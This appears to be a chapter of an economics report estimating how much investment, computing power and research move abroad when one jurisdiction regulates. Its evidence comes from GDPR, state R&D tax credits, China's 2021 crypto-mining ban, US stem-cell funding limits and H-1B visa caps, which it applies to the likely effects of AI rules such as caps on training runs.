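The climate estimates of leakage come from simulations, but economists can also study how businesses responded when a government acted alone. One prominent technology example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law enacted in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. Organisations must have a legal basis for using personal data, keep it secure, record what they do with it, and correct or delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

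The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU and to foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there. A European company that moves to the United States therefore remains subject to it unless it also gives up its European customers. Investors can avoid it more easily, by backing companies that never had European customers.

### Start-ups, cloud computing and apps

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared the change in venture investment in European technology start-ups with the change in the United States and the rest of the world, a method called difference-in-differences. Once enforcement began, European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was largest for companies that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers. It was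 much smaller in the two years between enactment and enforcement.

The size of the effect is less settled. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 draft by Jia, Jin and Wagman, put it at 18% fewer deals, according to *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) by ITIF, an American technology think tank. A later analysis by Jia and Wagman found 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together mean about half as much money. Those later figures come from a press release by DCI, which appears to be the same Data Catalyst that Wagman thanked for financial support in the 2018 draft.

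A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compared industries more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and the United States, before and after May 2018. In the exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. This matters because European start-ups depend on foreign money. Venture capital has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

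In an earlier version of the study, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported that American investors shifted towards ventures closer to home, and that joint deals with European lead investors partly made up for the decline. The shift is the best sign in these studies that some of the money moved instead of disappearing. But it doesn't give a leakage rate, because the average distance of deals would also fall if investors dropped their most distant ones and made no extra deals in the United States.

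In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) measured computing power directly from a large cloud provider's records. They compared about 16,000 European firms with about 16,000 American firms in the same industries and with similar earlier cloud use. In the second year of GDPR enforcement, the European firms stored about 23% less data and used about 14% less computing power than they would have if they had followed the American firms' trend (26% and 15% as differences in logarithms). The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018.

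The GDPR regulates data, but Demirer and colleagues concluded that it also reduced computing because firms use the two together and process less when data becomes more expensive. They estimated that compliance raised the cost of data by 22% on average. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers.

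The cloud records cover only one provider, and European firms may have moved their work to another provider or back to their own machines. Demirer and colleagues found similar declines among firms that used no other cloud provider, and larger declines among start-ups, which rarely own servers. Prices also followed the same path on both sides of the Atlantic. The declines were smaller, at 15% for storage and 11% for computing, in a broader sample that included firms whose industry was unknown.

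The largest estimated effects come from the app market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after enforcement began. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that the law would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run.

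This study is weaker evidence of cause than the other two. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and omitted a key variable, and that other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. It concluded that the published effects were probably too large. The totals also don't show whether developers outside Europe replaced those who gave up.

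### Why a gap between regions hides leakage

A difference-in-differences comparison uses the unregulated region to estimate what would have happened in the regulated one without the rule. This works only if the rule does not affect the unregulated region. When an investment moves from Europe to the United States, it lowers the European figure and raises the American one, so the gap between them counts it twice.

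Suppose that two regions, R and F, would each have invested $100 billion. R adopts a rule, and afterwards its investment is $20 billion below F's. Each row of this table fits that observation:

| Leakage rate | Change in R | Change in F | Change in world investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.25 | −16 | +4 | −12 |
| 1 | −10 | +10 | 0 |

For a measured gap G and a leakage rate ℓ, the loss in R is G/(1 + ℓ), and the loss to the world is G × (1 − ℓ)/(1 + ℓ). A researcher who knows only G can't work out either loss. Someone who treated the gap as a 20% effect and entered it in GATE would remove $40 billion from the world, which is too much in every row except the first.

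The relative size of the regions determines how serious the double counting is. Suppose the American venture market is four times as large as the European one, and the gap in deals is 26%. If no deals moved, European deals fell by 26%. If every lost deal moved to the United States, European deals fell by 22% and American deals rose by 5.5%. The gap is then a fair estimate of Europe's loss, but it is equally consistent with leakage rates of 0 and 1.

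The comparison would be much more misleading for a rule in the leading AI country. Suppose a region with 75% of the world's AI investment loses a tenth of it, and half of the lost investment moves to the other region. Investment there rises by 15%, so the gap between the two regions is 22%, more than twice the first region's actual loss of 10%.

Some press coverage of the venture study reported the gap as a fall. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* correctly described a 36% drop compared with start-ups elsewhere. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reported that investment in European start-ups had fallen by 36%, although it also described European activity as flat from 2017 to 2018 while activity elsewhere grew by 50%. If those figures are right, they would produce a gap of 33% without any fall in Europe. Europe may still have lost a third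 of the investment it would otherwise have had, but that conclusion assumes that none of the growth elsewhere came from money diverted from Europe.

On the other hand, the gap understates Europe's loss if the GDPR also held back companies in the comparison group. American start-ups with European customers must obey it too, and by early 2022, 157 countries had privacy laws of their own.

Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by including only firms that had used data centres in either Europe or the United States, but not both. They also found that European firms became no more likely than American ones to start using data centres across the Atlantic, so European firms probably didn't move the missing computing abroad. However, customers may have switched from European suppliers to American ones, which would raise computing in the comparison group.

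The restriction also removed the firms that could most easily shift work between regions. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't show multinationals moving data across borders. AI developers that rent data centres on several continents are more like the excluded multinationals than like the firms in the study. The study's low apparent leakage is therefore a better guide to ordinary businesses that use AI than to the companies that train it.

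Even with better data, the GDPR's effect on investment would be hard to isolate by studying that law alone, because it took effect across the whole EU on one day. Any change in American investment after May 2018 could be a response to the GDPR or to something else that changed that spring. To separate the two, economists need many jurisdictions that change their policies at different times and by different amounts.

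### R&D tax credits, measured on both sides

American states have provided that variation since 1982, when Minnesota introduced a tax credit for companies' research and development (R&D). By 2006, 32 states had one. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) uses these changes to estimate how R&D in a state responds to its cost there and in other states. The cost measure combines each state's credits and corporate taxes with federal taxes, interest rates and depreciation. The cost elsewhere is an average of other states' costs, with more weight on nearby states.

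He estimated that, in the long run, a 1% rise in a state's own R&D cost lowered its R&D by about 2.5%, and a 1% rise in other states' costs raised it by about 2.7%. If every state's cost rose by 1%, the two effects would roughly cancel out, so national R&D would barely change.

For states of equal size, the leakage rate is the second elasticity divided by the first, which is 1.1 in Wilson's main estimates. Because credits are subsidies, the rate is the share of one state's gain that other states lose, and a rate of about 1 means that states were competing for a fixed amount of research. The statistical uncertainty in the net effect would allow a rate from roughly 0.8 to 1.4.

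The precision of these estimates depends on how Wilson handled events that affected the whole country, such as recessions. The estimates above use a steady time trend and national output. When he more cautiously allowed each year to have its own effect, the implied leakage rate rose to 1.4, with a range from about 0.2 to 2.7. Averaging costs over all other states, instead of the nearest five, raised it to 3.7. It's hard to believe that a state's credit takes almost four dollars from other states for every dollar it attracts. Other states' costs have a positive effect in every version, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate as precise as "about 1".

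When Wilson left other states' costs out of the calculation, he estimated that a state's R&D had an elasticity of −2.2 with respect to its own cost. Someone who applied that number to the whole country would wrongly expect a national tax on research to cut R&D by 2.2% for every 1% rise in cost. Entering one country's observed loss in a one-economy model is the same mistake.

Chang (2012) raised the broader problem that the state of the economy affects tax policy as well as the other way round. If states introduce credits when their research is weak, some of the later recovery would have happened anyway. Wilson thought any such bias was negligible, because he got very similar results when he replaced current costs with earlier ones, which current R&D can't influence. That check wouldn't remove the bias if legislators acted on forecasts of R&D.

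Research might move less easily between countries than within one, because staff face visas, languages and different laws. *Is international R&D tax competition a zero-sum game?* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2015) repeated Wilson's analysis for ten EU countries from 1995 to 2007. A 1% rise in a country's own research cost lowered its R&D by about 1% in the long run, and a 1% rise in rival countries' costs increased it by about 1%. Both effects are smaller than in the United States, but the leakage rate is again about 1 because it depends on their ratio.

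Their more detailed results are less clear. The implied leakage rate is 0.8, 1.2 or 1.8, depending on how they averaged the rivals' costs. Costs at home and abroad tended to move together, so their effects were hard to separate. Corrado and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the effects were equal and opposite, but estimates this imprecise are also consistent with many other patterns. An alternative measure of the cost of capital gave no clear effect. They also cite earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and Rachel Griffith on eight rich countries, in which the response to foreign costs depended on whether the sample included the United States.

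*Cross-Border Effects of R&D Tax Incentives* (Knoll, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) found a pattern similar to Wilson's within multinationals in Europe. When one country made its incentives more generous, these companies invested more in research there and less elsewhere, and their worldwide R&D hardly rose. For AI, this suggests that if a rule made research more expensive in one country, a developer with laboratories in several countries would move much of the affected work to the others rather than give it up.

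Tax breaks abroad can also increase research at home. Some countries offer a patent box, a low tax rate on income from patents. Schwab and Todtenhaupt found that when a patent box opened abroad without requiring companies to do the research locally, multinationals did more research at home, by about 5.2% for each percentage point of tax advantage. They could book the profits in the low-tax country and leave the researchers where they were. A rule or subsidy tied to where research is done can therefore have the opposite effect on research elsewhere from one tied to where profits are booked.

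Knowledge also crosses borders without anybody moving. In a presentation, Raabe, Riedel and Voget (2023) reported that R&D tax incentives in one country produce knowledge spillovers that benefit firms in others, and named relocation as an opposing effect. Wilson's elasticities measure spending, so they don't capture these spillovers. If foreign AI developers also lose knowledge when a rule cuts domestic research, the leakage rate for progress could be below 1 even when the rate for spending is 1.

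### From many small decisions to a few large ones

The evidence on R&D tax credits and the GDPR suggests different leakage rates for AI, partly because a state's credit pays only for research done in that state, so a company can gain or lose it by moving its research. The GDPR applies to companies serving customers in the EU wherever those companies are based, which gives them little reason to relocate. The R&D estimates are therefore probably a better guide to the effects of a licence for training models in one country than to those of a safety standard for every model sold there.

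The amount of research that moves also depends on the size of the burden. If a rule raised the cost of AI research by 0.6%, the same percentage by which the GDPR raised software firms' production costs, Wilson's elasticity implies that the regulating state would lose about 1.5% of its research in the long run. Even with a leakage rate of 1, very little would move. But his estimates come from tax credits that changed research costs by a few per cent, and no tax credit has ever made research in a state impossible, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a cap that forbids the largest training runs outright.

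Elasticities are also averages over thousands of firms, so they can't predict what one company will decide, and there are so few frontier AI developers that one company's decision can change the leakage rate substantially. Suppose a country expects three large training projects, two costing $20 billion each and one costing $60 billion. If a new rule leads a developer to cancel one of the smaller projects, the leakage rate is 0. If the developer of the largest project then decides to build it abroad, the rate rises to 0.75, because $60 billion of the $80 billion the country lost has moved elsewhere.

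Large fixed projects should respond more slowly than research budgets. In Wilson's main estimates, about 60% of the eventual response to a change in cost came straight away. A company can cut a research programme within a year, but once it has paid for a data centre, it will usually keep running it even under a rule that would have stopped it from building there. Leakage may therefore be low for existing sites and high for future ones, although companies can move the computers out of an existing site, as Chinese cryptocurrency miners did in 2021.

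Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) argue in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* that compliance costs weigh most on young companies, and Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised data costs less for larger firms. A safety team or an audit would be a tiny part of the cost of a $60 billion project but might bankrupt a start-up. A rule requiring either could drive away much of a country's venture investment while leaving its leading developers in place, with little effect on the AI frontier. A cap on the size of training runs would have the opposite effect, since it would bind only the few developers able to reach it.

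Some investment stays in the regulating region but changes purpose. According to the *Academic report* of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, investment in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50% after the GDPR. An AI rule could similarly create demand for testing and security companies at home. That spending would reduce a country's total loss of investment, but it wouldn't replace training runs that move abroad.

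## China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining and the movement of computing power

In May 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining outright, whereas tax credits and privacy rules change the cost of an activity by a few per cent. Mining is the computation that records transactions in Bitcoin and similar currencies. Miners run machines that guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find it earns new coins. Because miners need little more than chips, cheap electricity and an internet connection, the ban is a good test of how fast computing power can leave a country. It probably gives an upper limit on how fast AI computing would leave.

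### Where the mining went

On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's highest administrative body, promised to crack down on mining. Provincial orders followed in Inner Mongolia on 25 May, Xinjiang on 9 June, Yunnan on 12 June and Sichuan on 18 June (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*). These four provinces did nearly 90% of China's Bitcoin mining. According to Dialogue Earth, some firms had seven days to close.

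The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge, has the best record of what happened next. It mapped Bitcoin mining by country from September 2019 to January 2022, measuring computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners combine their machines in pools, and a few pools told the centre which countries their members connected from. The centre acknowledges in its *Methodology* that these pools covered only 32–38% of the world's computing power, and that members could hide their location by connecting through a server in another country.

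Customs records give some support to the Cambridge map of mining. Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Crypto Mining*, found that countries with a larger share of mining on the map also imported a larger share of mining machines.

Before the ban, China's share of world bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Measuring the ban's effect from 2019 would wrongly include that decline.

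The world's total mining power fell by 38% in June, and recorded mining in China was zero in July and August. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the total fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban. The recovery took about six months from the low point and seven from the announcement.

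| Share of world Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The table combines those figures with the shares reported in *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021). Kazakhstan's gain partly reversed after power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes on miners. Russia's computing power fell by about a third between August and January, although cheap energy and a border with China had made it seem an obvious destination. The countries that gained most in the first three months were therefore not a reliable guide to where mining would settle.

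Fourteen large mining companies took more than two million machines out of China, according to a Financial Times count cited in DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021). George and colleagues found that American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to imports of similar electronics. The machines went mainly to states such as Texas and Georgia that already had large mining operations.

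Chinese miners were also used to moving. Each year, many of them took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power was cheap. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% in the 2020 season.

Bitcoin's rules gave miners outside China a further reason to expand. The mining puzzle becomes easier when computing power leaves the network, so miners as a group keep earning new coins at about the same rate. With 44% of the computing power gone, each remaining machine would earn about 80% more coins. AI has no equivalent automatic mechanism, although a developer could win customers from a foreign rival that had to withdraw a product.

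### Mining that stayed in China

Recorded mining in China jumped from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought it unlikely that miners had found or built so many hidden sites in one month. It suggested instead that many had kept operating through July and August, using foreign servers to disguise their location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

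Some miners also hid their machines. One told Forkast that he moved his from large mining farms to rural areas in less than a month. George and colleagues found a fall in electricity use in three of the four provinces but not in Sichuan, possibly because miners there could buy power from small dams outside the main grid.

Covert mining has continued in China despite the ban. The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reports that China had 14% of world mining at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share. A model that assumes a ban reduces the activity to zero would therefore have been wrong about China for at least four years. Covert mining also makes the leakage rate harder to measure, because computing power that stayed in China may appear to have moved abroad.

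### A leakage rate from the Cambridge figures

In May 2021, the last month in which China's mining was mostly legal, China had 70.9 EH/s of computing power, or 44% of the world total. The world therefore had about 161 EH/s, of which about 90 was outside China. The same calculation gives the totals for later months.

| Month | World | China, as recorded | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 EH/s | 71 EH/s | 90 EH/s |
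| August 2021 | 121 EH/s | 0 EH/s | 121 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 188 EH/s | 40 EH/s | 148 EH/s |

By August, China had lost 71 EH/s and the rest of the world had gained about 31, so the short-run leakage rate was 31/71, or 0.43. This assumes that China had no computing power in August, as reported. If China secretly had as much in August as it reported in September, it had lost about 40 EH/s, and the rest of the world had about 90, the same as in May. The leakage rate would then be close to 0. A rate between 0 and 0.4 after three months seems reasonable, since miners needed time to ship machines and find sites with spare power.

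The Cambridge map stops eight months after the ban, so its January 2022 figures are the closest available to a one-year estimate. By then China had lost 31 EH/s compared with May 2021, and the rest of the world had gained 58 EH/s. Dividing the gain by the loss gives 1.85, but this ratio wrongly attributes the whole change to the ban, because mining would probably have grown anyway.

World computing power rose from about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 161 in May, or 8% in four months. Another eight months at that pace would have taken it to 188 EH/s, almost exactly its actual level in January 2022. On this estimate, the one-year leakage rate is therefore about 1.

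The estimate depends heavily on how much mining is assumed to have grown without the ban. If it would have grown by 30% everywhere in those eight months instead of 17%, the rate falls to about 0.6. Faster growth is plausible because the price of Bitcoin was high for much of 2021, and Komaromi and colleagues found that imports of mining machines respond strongly to that price. The median country in their data imported 43% more mining hardware in 2021 than in 2020. Some of that increase was relocation from China, but some would have happened without the ban.

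### Lower leakage in electricity

George and colleagues measured electricity use instead of computing power. They compared Chinese provinces and American states that had large mining operations with those that did not, before and after May 2021. Electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours a month in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American mining states. Over about two years, the total rise was 31% of the total fall. For electricity from fossil fuels, it was 37%.

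Separate estimates for each country put China's loss at 4,679 gigawatt-hours and the United States' gain at 2,078, which would make the leakage rate 0.44. The American figure barely changes between the two methods, so the uncertainty is mainly about how much China lost.

These rates may be too low because they leave out Kazakhstan, Canada and every other destination. They may also be too high, because a rise in the price of Bitcoin would increase electricity use mainly in states with mining, and the comparison would count that increase as relocation.

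The difference from the Cambridge estimate also arises because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so computing power can recover fully even if electricity use does not. A government worried about emissions would care more about the lower rate, but the higher rate is the better comparison for AI capabilities because takeoff models depend on computing power, not the energy it uses.

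### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

A ban on new facilities, unlike a ban on existing ones, lets operators keep their machines where they are. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and began accepting proposals again in 2022. Existing data centres kept running. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had few data centres when the pause began and has since become one of the largest markets in Southeast Asia.

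Johor's growth is often described as spillover from Singapore. Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers without a noticeable delay, and it has more land and cheaper power. But much of the growth came after Singapore lifted the pause in 2022, during a worldwide boom in AI. Singapore still kept tight limits on new capacity after that.

The case is good evidence that new projects will cross a border, but not evidence of what share do, because nobody has observed how much either place would have built without the pause.

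Distance also matters. A data centre that answers users' requests has to be fairly close to them, which favours neighbouring countries. Training has no users waiting for a response, so a developer that could not build in one country could choose a site on another continent.

### Rules that attract data centres

Some rules bring computing into a country. Many governments restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, and a company that can't easily send data out may process it locally instead. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this with records of data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of those countries had adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR's.

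After the rules, countries had on average 0.7 more openings a year, an increase of 21%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or a fall. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle a lot of personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 openings a year, or 33%. Countries with below-median GDP had no increase.

Other explanations are possible, since a government that restricts data transfers might also subsidise data centres. To check this, Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked at cryptocurrency mining facilities, which could benefit from the same subsidies but don't depend on personal data, and found that openings did not rise. However, splitting the sample several ways makes it more likely that one group shows an effect by chance, and the difference between consumer-oriented countries and the others was only marginally significant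 (p = 0.06).

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also tested whether the extra data centres came at the expense of neighbouring countries, and found no sign of this within any of 22 world regions. The test could not detect a shift from Europe to North America. They considered such a shift unlikely because data centres have to be close to their users, but that argument is weaker for AI training.

More data centres do not necessarily mean more computing. In the study's model, tighter rules can reduce total computation while increasing investment at home, because companies compute less but do more of it locally. This would fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that European firms used less computing power after the GDPR. The main estimates count new sites, whatever their size. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also collected data on each site's installed power capacity, but the figures are for its latest configuration,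 so they overstate the original size of sites that later expanded.

Whether an AI rule draws computing power into a country or drives it out depends on what the rule restricts. A requirement to process domestic users' data at home could attract data centres that run AI models, whereas a cap on training runs gives developers no such reason to build locally.

### Moving an AI cluster

Mining machines work independently, so a miner can split 10,000 of them among ten warehouses. A large AI training run uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they usually need to be in one place with fast connections and powerful cooling. A developer leaving a country would need a building equipped for this, not only space and electricity.

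Electricity is probably a tighter limit. The rise in electricity use that George and colleagues measured in the five American states averaged about 2.8 gigawatts, spread over many sites. One AI developer might want a large part of that at a single site. Grid connections of that size often take years, and the developer may still have to pay for power it has contracted to buy in its home country.

Whether computing power can move also depends on the supply of chips. China makes most of the world's mining machines and did not restrict their export, whereas American export controls would prevent developers from taking advanced AI chips to some countries.

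Rapid growth makes it easier for AI computing capacity to relocate. If that capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, the chips installed today will provide about 30% of the world's total in one year and 9% in two. Companies can therefore put most future capacity in another country without moving existing chips. Most of the buildings for next year's chips are already under construction, which suggests that leakage would be low at first and higher after a year or two.

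Even then, the rest of the world might struggle to replace a large country's capacity. Suppose a country with 75% of the world's AI computing power stops adding any for two years, when the world total would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year. To replace all the lost capacity, other countries would need about 3.7 times as much computing power as they had planned. After China's ban, the rest of the world needed only about 1.8 times the mining capacity it already had to replace China's.

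Developers may also keep their chips in the country and put them to another use. Bitcoin machines can only mine, so Chinese owners had to move, hide or sell them. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, relied on general-purpose graphics chips until September 2022, when it switched to a system that needs hardly any computing. George and colleagues found that miners then used their chips to mine other currencies, which offset about 30% of the electricity saving. AI chips are similarly flexible. If a rule banned large training runs but allowed companies to run existing models, many owners would probably keep their chips where they were.

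### Using foreign data centres remotely

Developers can also rent computing power abroad. Chinese companies have done this in Southeast Asian data centres, where they can use American chips that export controls keep out of China. George and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing emissions, that AI data centres may be less mobile than mining farms but cloud companies can send work to facilities anywhere in the world.

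Renting is fast only if data centres have spare capacity. If foreign data centres are full, a developer that rents space in one displaces another customer, and total computing abroad does not rise. The leakage rate for computing power would be 0, but the rate for large training runs could still be 1, because chips that used to serve many small customers would now train one large model. A government that tracked only the number of chips in each country would not detect that large training runs had moved abroad.

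Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use the companies that rent out computing power to enforce AI rules. These companies could probably tell from the billing records and basic technical data they already keep whether a customer was training a large model and how much computation it used. They could not check details such as which data the customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

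A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a step in this direction by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Because the requirement concerned foreigners using American data centres, it would not have revealed an American developer training a model abroad. To learn of this, the United States would need reports from foreign providers or from the developer itself. Heim and colleagues therefore argued that several countries would have to adopt such a scheme together, or AI work would move to places with less oversight.

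## American limits on stem-cell research and skilled visas, and the movement of researchers

Researchers can't leave a country as easily as chips can, because they need visas and often have families and colleagues to consider. But research can move without them if someone abroad funds it, or if their employer hires other people in a foreign office. In the early 2000s, the United States restricted federal money for one kind of stem-cell research and cut the number of visas for skilled workers. Economists have studied how scientists and companies responded to both.

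### The 2001 limit on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing, but not for creating or studying new ones. Researchers could still use private, state or local money for any line if they kept this work physically separate from federally funded work. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

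Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how the policy affected later research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year from 1996 to 2007. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. Other countries were catching up in science anyway, so the citations to these 51 papers show how the American share of stem-cell citations would probably have changed without the policy.

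In 2001, American research on embryonic stem cells was 51% lower, relative to foreign research, than the comparison predicted. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003, then 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was 21%, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

Part of the shortfall came too early for the policy to have caused it. A paper usually appears six months to a year after the project starts, so few papers from 2001 could reflect an announcement made that August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to the 2000 presidential election, which left scientists unsure whether federal money would arrive. An AI rule could similarly reduce research while legislators were still debating it, and a comparison that starts when the rule takes effect would miss that part of the loss.

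The comparison is also imperfect before 2001, because American stem-cell research was already 36% below the predicted level in 1999 and 11% below in 2000, although the statistical evidence for both gaps is weak. Measured against the average for 1998 to 2000, the shortfall in 2003 was about 49% instead of 60%, and it had disappeared by 2007.

### Private money, state money and foreign colleagues

The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Furman and colleagues concluded from interviews that leading universities found it easier to replace federal money with private donations. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006.

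State money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so in December 2005, more than a year after American research had begun to catch up. According to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), states provided $250 million in 2007, though Furman and colleagues report that researchers had received only a limited part of the money states had approved by then. Publications rose quickly in the five states that began funding early and fell in states that never did. California alone produced 30% of American papers.

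Some American scientists worked with colleagues abroad. Papers with both American and foreign authors became less common in 2001 but showed no clear shortfall afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell further. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. From 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem-cell scientists worked with partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In other stem-cell research and in RNA interference, the ratio was 1.5.

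Scientists could also have switched to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy didn't restrict. When Furman and colleagues used that research as the comparison, they found an American shortfall of 36% in 2002 and 2003 and none after that. Switching would probably make this comparison less reliable, because it changes both fields at once. If scientists switch, a limit on one kind of research can also increase another kind in the same country. Developers under a cap on large training runs might similarly assign more people to smaller models.

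### Did world research fall or move?

The American shortfall is a gap between two regions so, like the estimates for European data protection law, it can't show on its own how much research moved abroad. The study's other estimates give some indication. Furman and colleagues report how citations to the stem-cell papers changed relative to those for RNA interference, and describe this as a worldwide change. But their model estimates the American difference separately, so the figure strictly describes the rest of the world. Combining this figure with the American shortfall gives the following results, assuming that the regions began with equal output, which is reasonable because their citation counts were similar before 2001:

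| Period | Change in the United States | Change elsewhere | Change in the world | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −42% | +19% | −11% | 0.5 |
| 2002–2003 | −56% | +7% | −24% | 0.1 |
| 2004–2007 | −9% | +28% | +10% | 3.3 |

None of the changes in other countries is statistically different from zero, though the numbers suggest that little research moved at first and that other countries later expanded by more than the United States had lost. For 2002 and 2003, the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall in foreign research to a doubling, so they can't show whether world research fell or moved. The 2004–2007 rate is especially unreliable because it is an uncertain gain divided by a small loss.

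Vakili and colleagues studied 1,847 papers published between 1999 and 2010 and found that the limits on stem-cell research had no significant effect on total American research. The United States had 34% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, about the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than its 29% share of those on other stem cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the American contribution.

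The two main studies disagree less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers in the field in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the years with the largest shortfall barely affect a total for the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues also counted a paper with authors in two countries once for each, so if an American scientist had the restricted work done in Israel and shared the authorship, the paper still counted toward the American total.

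The effect was clearer in the research that the policy targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues report that *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of this work fell after 2001. From 2002 to 2005, the share held by permissive countries was 17.8% higher than their share of embryonic stem-cell research as a whole. This work made up less than a tenth of the papers in the field, so totals for the whole field could hide most of the movement. Someone studying a cap on AI training would have the same difficulty if they counted all AI research instead of work on the largest models.

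Stricter rules had larger effects. Vakili and colleagues classified ten countries as restrictive, including Germany, Japan and Italy, most of which banned some of the research. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells but 28% of other stem-cell papers. Permissive countries produced 54% of the embryonic stem-cell papers and 43% of the others. Because shares add up to 100%, this comparison can't show how much of the lost research moved. The restrictive countries are still probably a better guide to an AI cap than the American case. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a limit on government funding like the American one would hardly affect them, whereas private money couldn't get around a legal ban.

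The American limit may also have encouraged competitors. Vakili and colleagues quote interviews in China, India and Brazil, where people working on regenerative medicine saw American reluctance as a chance to establish themselves in the field.

### Visa limits and hiring in foreign offices

Frontier AI companies keep much of their work secret, so they are more likely to get around a rule through their own foreign offices than through foreign co-authors. The best evidence on foreign offices comes from the H-1B, a temporary American visa that employers request for jobs that usually require a degree. In the 2004 fiscal year, the annual limit on new H-1B visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and it has been too low to meet demand ever since.

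*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020) links visa records to government data on 2,263 American multinationals. It compares companies that applied for many H-1B visas per American employee in 2001 with companies that applied for none. After the limit on these visas fell, the first group increased employment at its foreign offices and subsidiaries by 27% more than the second. The difference appeared in 2005 and grew over time. Research staff abroad also increased in the years for which the data count them separately.

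Almost all of the effect came from the companies that depended most on the visas. Most of the extra jobs were in Canada, India and China. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so companies could hire people there whom they had been unable to bring to the United States. Canada is close to many American headquarters, and its looser immigration rules let companies bring in workers from other countries. Heavy users of the visas were also about 6% more likely than non-users to start doing research in a country where they had done none.

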